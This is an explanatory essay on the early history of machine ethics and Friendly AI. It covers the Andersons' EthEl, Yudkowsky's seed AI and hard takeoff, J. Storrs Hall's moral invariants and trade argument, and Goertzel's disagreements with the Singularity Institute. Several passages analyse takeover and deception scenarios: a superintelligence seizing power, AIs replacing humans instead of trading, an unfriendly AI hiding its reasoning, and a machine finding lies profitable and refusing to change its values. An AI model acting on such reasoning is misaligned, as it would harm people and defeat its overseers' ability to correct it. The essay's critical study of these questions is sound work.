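# How AGI Researchers Linked Machine Ethics and Friendly AI: Hall, Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

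## Machine ethics, Friendly AI and the AGI researchers

Machine ethics and Friendly AI are two lines of research on how to make artificial intelligence behave well toward people. Philosophers and computer scientists in universities developed machine ethics during the 2000s, mostly for narrow systems such as medical advisers and robots that care for the elderly. Friendly AI came from outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set it out in 2001 as a way to keep a future superhuman intelligence benevolent. The institute was a small non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A few researchers trying to build general-purpose AI took an interest in both fields. Among them, J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel wrote the most, and Goertzel worked with the Singularity Institute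 for a time while rejecting some of its central beliefs.

### Machine ethics

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson collected early work on machine ethics in their 2011 book *Machine Ethics*. They describe the field as an attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that the machines act responsibly through their own decisions. They distinguish this field from the ethics of using machines, where the user is always responsible for avoiding harm. A robot vacuum needs its own safeguards because, unlike an ordinary vacuum cleaner, it has no user steering it who can answer for what it does.

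The Andersons thought even very simple robots raised the problem. In one demonstration video they discussed, a reminder robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, tells her to show it the empty pillbox and then lectures her on the importance of taking her pills. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests she knows.

The Andersons' own program for this kind of situation, EthEl, is a good example of how the field worked. They began with a common dilemma in medicine: a competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The Andersons scored each action from −2 to +2 on each duty, according to how far it violates or satisfies that duty, which yielded 18 possible cases. They gave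 a learning program four of these cases, with the answers on which ethicists agreed, and the program derived a rule that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or forgo a large benefit.

EthEl applied the same rule to medication reminders. A doctor enters the time the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, the benefit of taking it, and the number of hours before either takes full effect. The scores change as the hours pass, and the program reminds the patient or, after a refusal, alerts the doctor when the rule calls for it.

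This result is small because it covers one type of dilemma with two options, and the rule was already implicit in the ethicists' judgments. But the narrowness was partly deliberate. Susan Anderson argued that machines work in "specific, limited domains", so their ethics need not settle every question. She also argued that designers should keep machines from acting alone where there is real controversy about the right behaviour.

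### Friendly AI and the hard takeoff

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make plans about the real world. He meant the term to cover these systems from that point on, even if they became far more intelligent than humans. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being slow-witted or misinformed, because it would fail once the AI became smarter or better informed.

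Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI", a single program designed to improve itself. In recursive self-improvement, which he called recursive self-enhancement, an AI redesigns itself to be more capable and so becomes better at redesigning itself. For example, a program competent at programming could change its own code to become more intelligent, then find improvements that the earlier version would have missed, and continue this cycle without human help. Its progress would accelerate if each round made the next one quicker or more fruitful, but would flatten out if good changes became harder to find faster than the AI gained skill. Yudkowsky expected acceleration. He also pointed out that an AI could add computing hardware and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire.

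A hard takeoff is a very fast rise by this route from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky estimated that it would take weeks or hours, while a slow takeoff, which others called a soft takeoff, would take months or years. He considered a hard takeoff the most likely outcome. He thought the first AI to go through one would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", because it could develop advanced nanotechnology before anyone else.

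Yudkowsky based the case for designing around this scenario on caution as well as on his forecast. An engineer planning a toll bridge assumes light traffic when estimating revenue cautiously, but designs the structure for far more traffic than anyone expects, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of caution. He argued that an AI that stays friendly with nanotechnology at its disposal will probably be safe running a city's traffic lights, but an AI that is safe running traffic lights may not stay friendly with nanotechnology. By his rough calculation, a 0.1% chance of the superhuman AI, with billions of lives at stake, would count for as much as the certainty of the traffic controller, with a few million at stake. He did not mean the arithmetic strictly, but he held that stakes should matter alongside probabilities.

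He split the design problem into three parts. "Content" is what the AI should decide in a given case, "acquisition" is its ability to learn this, and "structure" is whatever makes it want to learn. He regarded structure as the problem unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would certainly make mistakes about morality, so they had to build an AI that would treat those mistakes as errors to correct, even while it rewrote its own mind.

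Yudkowsky's work differs most clearly from the Andersons' in how it treats failure. Engineers can recall a robot that bullies its patient and give it a better rule, but Yudkowsky cautiously assumed that the first version of an AI to reach superhuman intelligence must contain no unrecoverable error. The Andersons considered ethical work on existing robots overdue, whereas Yudkowsky was preparing for a machine that nobody yet knew how to build and whose builders would have to make it safe beforehand. The Andersons wanted a principle that the machine could cite to justify itself, so they derived one from cases that experts agreed on and tested it in a program. Yudkowsky worked out a goal system on paper. He saw little value in lists of prohibitions, wanted an AI that could handle any moral question a human could, and advised designers to assume that an unfriendly AI could hide its reasoning.

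The boundary was not strict. The last part of the Andersons' book is about the future of the field and includes Hall's chapter "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines".

### The AGI community

Hall and Goertzel belonged to a group of researchers who wanted to build what they called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and act across many domains as a person can. They contrasted this with "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess.

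In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel traced the term to a book he and the software developer Cassio Pennachin were editing in about 2002. Their working title was "Real AI", which seemed bound to annoy everyone else in the field. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned afterwards that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997. He never took "general" literally, since any real system will be better at some problems than at others, but he liked the similarity to the "general intelligence" that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

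The preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) also defined AGI researchers by their intent, as people explicitly trying to engineer general intelligence in the short term. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that a 2006 workshop he organised with the futurist Bruce Klein in Bethesda, Maryland, showed him how many AI researchers had such projects but kept quiet about them for fear of their reputations. The first full conference, AGI-08, followed in Memphis in March 2008, and the series became annual. Goertzel kept it neutral between technical approaches, so logicians, neuroscientists and roboticists all presented work there. The Memphis meeting also had a workshop on the ethical and social implications of AGI.

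Goertzel's own attempt at AGI was an AI engine called Novamente, which was also the name of the company. He and Pennachin were the engine's chief architects. The design combined several methods of learning and reasoning over one shared store of knowledge. To earn money, the company aimed at a more modest product. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from about 2008, lists its business as intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds. Goertzel and his colleagues started OpenCog, the open-source successor, with code from Novamente.

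Much of the early argument between Goertzel and Yudkowsky took place on SL4, an email list for people interested in the singularity, the upheaval they expected from smarter-than-human intelligence. Their main disagreement, over how quickly an AI would become more intelligent, appeared almost from the start. In a message of October 2000, Yudkowsky reported that the two had been trading comments on Friendly AI and that Goertzel seemed to picture an AI that grew more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was likelier, or at least that designers should prepare for one.

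Yudkowsky asked for an account of Novamente's goal system, and Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, sent the list a hasty draft on Friendly AI from the book he was writing about the project. Two months later, Yudkowsky replied to him about whether an AI's highest goal would stay stable. In a May 2003 message, another participant, Hibbard, quoted Goertzel's explanation of the list's disagreements. Goertzel thought the key division was between people who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely, through one radical insight and a favourable run of self-improvement in a particular system, and people who expected true AI to arrive gradually.

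### J. Storrs Hall

Hall came to the subject from computer architecture and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Hall spent most of 1977 to 1997 in computing posts at Rutgers University, where he received his doctorate in 1994. He is best known for "Utility Fog", a proposed swarm of tiny robots that would link to form a material of almost any shape. He later co-founded Nanorex, a nanotechnology company, and in 2009 became president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field.

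J. Storrs Hall published the essay "Ethics for Machines" online in 2000, several years before machine ethics had its own journal issues and symposia. His book *Beyond AI* followed in 2007, and Cosmos' author profile, *J. Storrs Hall*, calls it the first full-length non-fiction treatment of machine ethics. The profile also places him on the programme committee of the AGI conferences. He spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit on a revision of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

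Hall also designed AGI systems, and self-extension was central to them. At the Memphis conference he presented Variac, an experimental design that would learn by modifying itself, including its ability to learn. A year later he offered a more detailed scheme in *The robotics path to AGI using Servo Stacks* (Hall, 2008). He observed that the brain evolved to control a body, so the higher mental functions are probably body controllers that evolution has turned to new uses. A servo compares a target with a measurement and adjusts something to close the gap, as a thermostat does. Hall proposed stacking many of them, with low servos for muscle strength and joint angles, servos above them for steps and the route across a room, and higher ones for tasks such as serving coffee. Each would learn from records of what had happened when it acted.

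Hall put an "autogenous kernel" at the base of his design, a small set of built-in abilities that lets the system construct further layers, each better at construction than the one before. He planned to test it with a robot torso that could learn to handle wooden blocks and talk about them. Though this was far from a superintelligence, Hall was trying to design a self-improving machine himself when he wrote about the morals of such machines.

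### Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

Goertzel started university at 15 and chose mathematics for his doctorate, partly because the AI of the 1980s seemed to him to have little to do with real intelligence. He taught in mathematics, computer science and cognitive science departments in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before moving into the software industry, where he worked on an earlier AI system, Webmind. He later founded SingularityNET and became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the maker of the robot Sophia.

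Goertzel's relations with the Singularity Institute began warmly. The opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* include his endorsement of it as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He described what followed in a 2010 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Novamente jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, though he says he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. They occasionally talked of working in a more unified way, but nothing came of it, which he thought ordinary for a small organisation.

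OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* records that from January 2008 the Institute paid one full-time engineer and one part-time developer to work on the software. The Institute was thus funding an AGI project whose leader doubted Yudkowsky's case for preparing for a hard takeoff, which the Institute had published.

By Goertzel's account, the arrangement weakened considerably when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which no longer described his work. He told this story without bitterness. He praised the Institute's summits, sat with Vassar on the board of the futurist association Humanity+ and stayed on as an adviser, a role he still held in 2013. This is his version, but the Alignment Forum, a discussion site close to the Institute, gives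 the same title, joint funding and advisory role in its entry on him.

In the same post, he attacked what he called the Institute's "scary idea", that AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Even then, the two sides had much in common. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange from January 2012, began with a list of shared beliefs. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, supposed that he and Goertzel both thought AGI was likely within the century, saw humanity as being on a risky course, and did not expect people to halt technological progress voluntarily.

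### Three positions

Yudkowsky held that the designers of a self-improving AI must work out, before it takes off, how to keep it benevolent through every change it makes to itself. Goertzel, in the post that IEET carried, wanted researchers to build early, limited AGI systems, study both their ethics and their intelligence by experiment, and decide about superhuman AI once they had a tested theory. Hall, in a 2006 lecture that Terasem published as *Ethics for Machines*, advised designers to give AIs initial traits that favour good conduct and that would survive self-improvement. He expected such machines to become humanity's moral superiors.

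## Hall's case for machines with a conscience

Hall had argued since 2000 that people should deliberately build machines that are morally better than themselves. He discussed a draft of his essay "Ethics for Machines" with participants at a gathering called "Confronting Singularity". When he finished the essay, the Foresight Institute announced it with a strong recommendation from the institute's chairman, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

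Hall returned to the subject in his 2006 lecture, in *Beyond AI* (2007), and in his 2011 chapter for the Andersons' book. In 2000 he had wanted to give machines a conscience that could overrule self-interest. By 2007 he expected a machine that understood its situation and planned far ahead to behave well largely out of self-interest.

### Moral codes as evolved rules

In the essay, Hall used the word "machine" for anything that behaves according to a set of rules, whatever its material. This includes both computer programs and the United States government. An official who decides whether the facts of a case meet a legal condition acts as a sensor, and the law then determines the outcome. Hall did not mean the term as an insult, since he thought the liberal democracies, which run more by rule, were significantly less evil than the most murderous governments of the twentieth century, which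 were autocracies under individuals such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. He was concerned with who is responsible for what a machine does. People blame the designer or operator of an ordinary machine, but no single person designs or operates a government. Hall expected the behaviour of future computers to emerge in the same way, from choices by many people and eventually by other machines.

He also expected these computers to match human intelligence and then far exceed it. A dollar bought about a billion times more computing power in 2000 than in 1950, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop before that happened. Humans would then be the lower-order creatures, and their welfare would depend on what the machines considered their duties.

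Hall opened the essay with Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He thought such a rule would fail in a machine smarter than its authors. The rule makes humans a special case and gives the machine no reason of its own to obey, so the machine could find a loophole, reinterpret the wording or reprogram itself. Hall wanted an ethics that would be as valuable to the machine as to people. The machine would probably want to build robots smarter than itself, and it would then want them to behave well for the same reason humans want it to.

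Hall explained ethics by comparing moral codes with grammars. Children pick up the grammar of their native language without studying it, because the human brain is ready to learn grammars of a certain kind. Hall proposed a similar "ethical instinct", an inborn readiness to learn and obey the moral code of the surrounding culture. Codes differ between cultures as languages do, but only within the limits the instinct sets. People who lack a suitable code can improvise one, much as people without a common language improvise a pidgin.

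He then explained why evolution would produce this instinct. In many social situations each person does best by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if all do so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. People in pre-scientific societies also failed to understand many long-term effects of their actions. For both reasons, a group could benefit from following a rule that went against self-interest and common sense. Hall thought the rules could even begin at random. Groups with helpful rules would grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. As long as the rules did more good than harm on average, genes for following them and for killing those who broke them would spread too.

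Hall called this theory "ethical evolution". It explains why right and wrong feel deeper than custom, since a rule that people could easily reason away would not last for generations. It also led him to the conservative conclusion that a people would probably fare badly if it dropped its rules and agreed that everyone should do whatever best advanced the security and prosperity of all. He reasoned that humans have an instinct for following rules but none for calculating what is best for everyone, and that old rules often reflect effects that individuals do not foresee. People who revise their own morality also tend to adjust it to suit themselves. He allowed that computer simulation might eventually help reformers do better.

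Hall used corporations as his example of powerful machines without a conscience. The law requires them to try to make a profit, and they influence the laws that are supposed to restrain them. They have nothing like the instinct that makes a person learn the local standards and follow them even when this means giving something up. Hall pointed out that we would harshly judge a person whose only scruple was to obey the law. He thought building AIs like this, but more powerful than people, would be "a blatantly stupid thing to do".

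If the theory is right, AIs would eventually evolve consciences without human help, but only after most societies of AIs had wasted their strength fighting one another and died out. Rather than wait, Hall wanted researchers to understand the human moral sense in enough technical detail to build one into a machine. He thought an AI as intelligent as its makers would follow the same reasoning and thank them for it.

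Hall ends the essay by claiming that we have a duty to build machines better than ourselves. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what society people would choose if they did not know their place in it. Hall included being a machine among the possible places. He imagined an otherwise human world with "robotic demigods", wise and sensitive machines superior to people in every way. He argued that anyone choosing blindly should prefer that world to ours, since they might be a demigod and, if not, would still live in a world the demigods had improved. He also argued that our moral superiors would take better care of whatever we value, from the arts to the biosphere. These conclusions follow easily because he stipulated that the machines are wise and good, but it is hard to build such machines and to know that one has succeeded.

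### Voss's objections

Peter Voss, like Hall a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, thought the essay was wrong at a more basic level. His *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* listed his objections in a few lines and referred readers to his own essay, "Ethics for Transhumans", for an alternative.

Voss's best objection is that Hall confused description with prescription and never justified his underlying goal, which Voss called "group dynamism". Hall's theory describes which codes spread. The societies that benefit from them become more numerous, more enviable and stronger in war, and they send out missionaries. Hall then used much the same measure to decide what is right. He wrote that it is probably moral for corporations to exist, because Western societies with corporations have been more dynamic than others. But a society can grow more dynamic by conquest, and Hall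 counted codes that allowed slavery among the viable ones, so viability cannot explain why slavery is wrong. The difference between viability and morality matters even more with AI, because a society of machines could be numerous, strong and dynamic with no humans in it.

Voss also complained of confusion about duty. If duties come from codes that societies have evolved, a duty to create superhuman machines must come from such a code, and Hall did not name one. Hall's appeal to the things we already value is more promising because it does not depend on the evolutionary theory. But it requires some assurance that the machines would value the same things, which the theory does not provide.

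As Voss said, Hall rejected a morality derived purely by reason. He did so because a philosopher who starts from first principles has to choose them, and because terms such as "universal" can be interpreted in many ways. Hall asked whether a law that everybody must put redheaded white males first would count as universal. Still, Voss had found a tension in Hall's position. Hall expected an intelligent AI to keep its conscience because it would see the logic of having one. If reasoning is enough for that, then reason can support morality. If it isn't, the AI could remove its conscience as easily as it could remove Asimov's law.

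The complaint that Hall condemned self-interest and common sense is less fair. Hall's rules keep people from pursuing what they *perceive* as their interest, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma both players gain from that restraint. Voss's last objection was that Hall had failed to see how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness. Hall had considered consciousness but set it aside, because he thought we do better to treat a machine that acts conscious as if it were. He gave intelligence a small role in the essay, where he held that inherited codes hold more wisdom than the people who follow them, but he gave it a much larger role later.

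### The world model and the utility function

Hall began the 2006 lecture by denying that artificial intelligence existed. He argued that the intelligent part of playing chess is learning how to play, and that a chess program's programmers had done that part for it. He called such programs "artificial skills" and blamed their builders for any harm they caused. The difficult cases would come with machines that learned for themselves and understood the world in ways their makers did not.

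Hall used a simplified design, like a chess program's, to show what would be difficult. Its world model contains what the machine knows and predicts the result of each action it might take. Its utility function rates each predicted result as better or worse. The machine then takes the action whose result is rated best.

A learning machine can improve its world model by doing something like science. It predicts, observes what happens and corrects the model. It cannot correct its utility function this way, because that function is its only standard of good and bad.

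A little algebra shows how strong this obstacle is. Let W(a) be the result that the world model predicts for action a, and let U be the utility function. The machine chooses the action a that maximizes U(W(a)). Suppose it considers replacing U with a new function V, under which it would choose another action, b. It must judge the replacement by U, and U(W(b)) cannot be higher than U(W(a)), because a already had the highest score. By its present standards, the machine can never gain from the change and will usually lose. The one important exception is when others can see what the machine values and treat it accordingly, because a change of values may then bring benefits that a change of action alone would not.

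Hall thought that even a machine that started out with the right values should not have them fixed, because its understanding would change so much that they would not stay right. He cited the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who doubted that a mind that had become great would feel much kinship with its earlier self. The concepts in the machine's original utility function might no longer apply to anything in its new world model. Hall wanted machines to be capable of moral growth, like a child whose morality at first amounts to "mine, mine, mine" but who later comes to judge more subtly.

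He set out the model more carefully in his chapter *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011). Real minds, human or artificial, mix the two parts and work by rules of thumb. Only programs for narrow, structured domains such as chess separate them cleanly. Hall defended the model as an ideal by citing a theorem of economics. If an agent's preferences cannot be expressed as a single numerical score for every state of the world, others can offer it a series of trades that it willingly accepts but that leave it worse and worse off by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left. Hall concluded that designers should bring AIs as close to the model as possible when the decisions matter. But the theorem only requires consistency,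 and a machine could consistently prefer a world without people.

### Moral invariants

Hall, who trained in mathematics, based his answer on the idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. A triangle's area, for example, stays the same when the triangle slides across a page. He thought the good traits that designers gave an AI at the start had to be invariants, whether the AI later improved itself or built a successor. He gave a few examples but said that the search for invariants was the important part.

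The love of knowledge is the simplest of them. A machine will pursue any goal better if it understands the world, so a machine that updates its world model rationally will always value learning.

Hall expected machines to evolve self-interest. Engineers copy the features that work into the next generation of machines. Once AIs take part in the design, an AI with a motive to promote its own ideas will have more influence on the next generation than one that promotes the ideas of humans. Hall thought self-interest would then spread whether people liked it or not. He also saw some good in it, because a machine that cares what happens to it has reason to worry about retaliation, and the community can steer it with rewards and punishments.

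Hall's argument for guaranteed trustworthiness rests on game theory. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which small computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with more copies of the successful ones in each new generation. Populations of cooperators emerged, even though cheating always wins a single game. Hall described a "moral ladder" in the results. The strategy that emerged from a population was often slightly nicer than the average around it, but the much nicer strategies of later generations could not have survived among the early cheats. An AI could learn from a book that its best chance lay in being a little nicer than its neighbours and in finding others who were doing the same.

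An AI would also need to convince others of its values, and Hall suggested it could do so by publishing the source code of its utility function, which would not reveal what it knew. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the twentieth chapter of Hall's *Beyond AI*, relates this idea to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a being that predicts people's choices puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will leave behind another thousand dollars in plain view. At the moment of choice, taking both always looks better, so the million goes to players who can bind themselves beforehand. Hall thought humans bind themselves through strong emotions. Revenge rarely benefits the avenger once the wrong has happened, but a reputation for seeking it no matter what deters attackers. AIs could use open code as the guarantee instead of emotions.

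The remaining trait is a long planning horizon. Early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, and one might take a pawn with its queen without seeing that it would lose the queen on the next move. A machine that looks further ahead does better, so Hall expected AIs to keep any tendency to extend their planning horizon. He argued that a longer horizon also favours honesty in an AI living among other intelligent minds, because somebody will probably discover a deception eventually. The AI could follow "honesty is the best policy" as a general rule that proves right on average, without having to foresee each discovery.

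Experience cannot correct the utility function, so Hall ingeniously moved much of morality into the world model, which experience can correct. "Honesty is the best policy" then becomes a prediction about what works best, and that prediction can be false. An AI surrounded by creatures that cannot detect its lies, or cannot do anything about them, would find that honesty is not the best policy toward them, and a better learner would find this out sooner. The conscience Hall proposed in 2000 was meant to constrain an AI in just such a case. But in *Beyond AI*, Hall wrote that AIs should have less need for the mechanisms by which morality overrides common sense, because they would see further than people do.

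The other traits have a similar weakness. Hall chose them because they serve a machine with almost any goal, so they reveal very little about which goal it has. A love of knowledge is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, also looked for tendencies that advanced AIs of any design would share, and he concluded that designers would have to counteract them to prevent harm. Self-interest makes an AI manageable only for those with the power to reward or punish it. An open utility function might accurately show that the AI has no interest in people, and the AI could also edit the function after publication. Hall thought emotions were useless as guarantees in a self-improving AI because it could always delete them, but the same objection applies to code unless something prevents further changes.

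Hall had one more candidate, intelligence itself. He argued in *Beyond AI* that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter. The human genes behind the moral sense have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet people who once lived in small tribes at near-constant war now live peacefully in societies that span continents. He also noted that criminality falls as IQ rises. But all this evidence comes from humans, who on his theory are born with an ethical instinct. He called an AI without that instinct or a learned ethic a "superhuman psychopath", however intelligent it might be. He also pointed out that *Homo sapiens* exterminated its nearest relatives while spreading across the globe.

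Hall's invariants give AIs of roughly equal strength good reasons to deal honestly with one another. People would be at a disadvantage in such a community, because they deceive themselves about their own motives and have no source code to publish. Hall acknowledged that AIs might refuse to deal with us if we turned out to be the most selfish and least honest thinking creatures. He added that we would deserve this, but hoped we would improve enough to earn the machines' company.

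### The case against a hard takeoff

Hall thought people would have some time to influence the outcome, but he did not expect everyone to use it well. Armies do not want weapons that question orders on moral grounds, and companies put profit first, so he considered it almost certain that someone would build a superhuman psychopath, probably within two decades. The machine could dominate the world if a hard takeoff followed, but if AIs improved gradually, it would be one of many with different goals, and the better ones could organise against it.

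He doubted that a hard takeoff was possible with the hardware of the time. By his estimate, only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run an AI within the human range of ability. These machines cost many millions of dollars, and nobody had bought them for AI experiments. An AI would only roughly match a normal person even if it had one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers or Google's entire network of PCs to itself.

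The software was further behind. Automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI, and Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers. The first AI to become a competent computer scientist would add one more researcher to a field already working hard to improve AI. Hall did not expect AIs to speed up progress noticeably until those working on the problem rivalled the whole human research community. He thought extra money and talent would speed it up before then, once the public believed there had been a breakthrough.

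Learning also takes time. People need years to mature and about another decade to become expert in a field, and engineers need years to turn a theory into working software. Hall predicted that the first systems would be full of bugs and perform like slow, inexperienced humans. In the journal article *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) recalled that researchers had tried for half a century to build a program that could keep improving itself and had consistently failed.

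Hall considered two ways he might be wrong. One was that criminals could run an AI on a botnet, a network of hijacked home computers. He estimated that the whole internet had the processing power of 10 human brains, using Ray Kurzweil's figure for the brain, or 10,000, using the roboticist Hans Moravec's lower figure. He thought Kurzweil's figure was more realistic for scattered machines with slow connections. By that figure, a single botnet would have less than a tenth of one brain's power, because it would command less than 1% of the internet's total.

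The other possibility was that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was right and intelligence needs far less computing power than most people think. Aeroplanes fly with far fewer moving parts than birds, and a mind might allow a similar simplification. If someone found a simple, universal learning algorithm, ordinary offices would already have the hardware to run it. Hall thought Minsky was closer to the truth than most of the field recognised, but still expected any adaptable, self-improving AI to need a great deal of computationally intensive trial-and-error search. He concluded that a full decade would most likely pass between the first truly general self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than humans.

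This is a reasonable case against an overnight takeoff starting from the machines of 2007, but it is much weaker for the end of Hall's decade. He expected AIs to reproduce by simple copying, so a competent AI scientist would remain one scientist only while hardware was scarce. In the 2000 essay he put the growth in computing power per dollar at a factor of 1.5 every year, or about 58 over ten years. He said in *Beyond AI* that better algorithms had brought speedups of roughly the same size. If both trends held, the money that ran one artificial scientist at the start of the decade would run more than 3,000 at the end, enough to rival a sizeable research community.

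Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argue that progress that is gradual for ten years may become abrupt later, because the human share of the work limits its speed. Halving that share can at most double the rate, but reducing it to 1% could raise the rate about a hundredfold. They also report Hall's economic argument that an AI should not withdraw to work on improving itself, because it would fall behind the rest of society. It would do better to concentrate on what it is good at and trade for everything else. They point out that a community of AIs trading with one another could improve rapidly together and leave humans behind.

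### Trade with stronger partners

Hall thought that even then, humans would still have a role through trade. He relied on the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four of the more complicated doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You both work eight hours, you on widgets and Joe on doohickeys, and then you give him 12 widgets for his 8 doohickeys.

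| | Makes in eight hours | Has after the trade | Time to make the same alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 64 widgets | 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys | 8.5 hours |
| Joe | 8 doohickeys | 12 widgets | 12 hours |

You save half an hour and Joe saves four hours. Both of you gain because you give up two widgets to make a doohickey while Joe gives up only one, so any exchange rate between one and two widgets per doohickey, such as the one and a half used here, benefits you both. Hall concluded that AIs would still gain from trading with people, however much more productive the AIs became.

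The arithmetic is correct, but the stronger party's gain shrinks as the gap widens. Suppose you become a thousand times faster and Joe stays the same. You could make his eight doohickeys yourself in 7.2 seconds, and the 12 widgets you trade for them take 5.4 seconds to make. The day's trade saves you 1.8 seconds, and the trouble of dealing with Joe could easily cancel that saving.

A worse problem is that the example assumes both parties securely possess their time, tools and workshops. In Hall's original numbers, the half hour you save by trading is worth four widgets. If you could evict Joe and put a copy of yourself at his bench, the copy would make 64 widgets a day. Before the costs of copying and eviction, you would gain sixteen times as much by replacing Joe as by trading with him. People cannot copy themselves, but Hall expected AIs to do so easily.

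Yudkowsky (2024) made this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replying to people who argue that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In his example, two countries trade hot dogs for buns, which cuts the labour needed by the more productive country from 26 hours to 25 and by the less productive one from 50 to 45. He accepted the law of comparative advantage but disputed the conclusion drawn from it, because the calculation assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, feeding a horse was not always profitable, and many were sent to glue factories. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. Yudkowsky likewise saw no reason to expect people to produce more from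 a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could.

According to the online essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the theory does not predict mutual benefit if one side can force the other to work or take its resources. Another online essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have guarantees to protect them, and that trade gives no extra security to people without them. This seems right, because in Hall's example something outside the market, such as a police force, stops you from taking Joe's workshop.

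Defenders of the trade argument can reply that people will keep such protections. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are imperfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and trade, and that they will also control the wealth that automation creates. That would answer Yudkowsky if human control of the wealth were secure, but this is the point in dispute. Even secure property would not guarantee good wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what anyone earns. It also notes that 78% of people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today.

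The World Bank figures cited in Hall's book are better evidence for peaceful dealing. They put average wealth in high-income countries at $439,063 per person, of which natural resources make up only about 2%. Some 80% is intangible, mainly people's skills and the value of their institutions. A thief who took the land would miss most of the wealth, and might destroy it by driving out the people. This gives humans a good reason not to plunder one another, but the reason is weaker for a machine that can do everything those people do, since their skills would be worth little to it and their land and energy would still be useful.

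Hall had seen much of this difficulty himself. In a passage headed "The Bad News", he warned that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, and that the differences might depend more on who got an early lead in acquiring resources. He admitted that this could remove the evolutionary pressure toward reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours on which his moral ladder depends. He added that any goal gives an agent a reason to want control of resources, because another agent would use them for something else. Even two agents instructed to seek the good of humanity would have this reason, since they may disagree about what that good is. Hall was comparing AIs with one another, but by his own forecast the gap between AIs and people would eventually be at least as wide.

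## Goertzel and Yudkowsky on an AI's highest goal, 2002

Hall looked for traits that an AI would keep through every redesign. In the spring of 2002, Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about a narrower version of the same problem: which value belongs at the top of an AI's goals, and whether it would stay there once the AI began rewriting itself. Both rejected fixed moral rules written into the program, as Hall had, and expected people to teach the AI much of its morality.

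### Friendliness as the supergoal

Yudkowsky started by distinguishing means, or subgoals, from ends, or supergoals. A subgoal is worth pursuing only for what it leads to. For example, someone opens the car door to get in and drive to work, but will take the train if the keys are missing. A supergoal is desirable in itself and gives every other goal its value. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the only supergoal is Friendliness.

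An event gains value when the AI predicts that it will lead to something the AI values. Suppose the AI scores doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so that A is worth the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of bringing A about, E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. E loses this value as soon as the AI learns that E doesn't lead to A.

Under this design, an AI would keep itself running and improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people later. A plan that did nothing for Friendliness would never look desirable to the AI, so Friendliness would not have to overrule a selfish drive. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a second supergoal just to get the AI to concentrate on it. Programmers want the AI to improve because humanity will benefit, he argued, and the AI should want it for the same reason.

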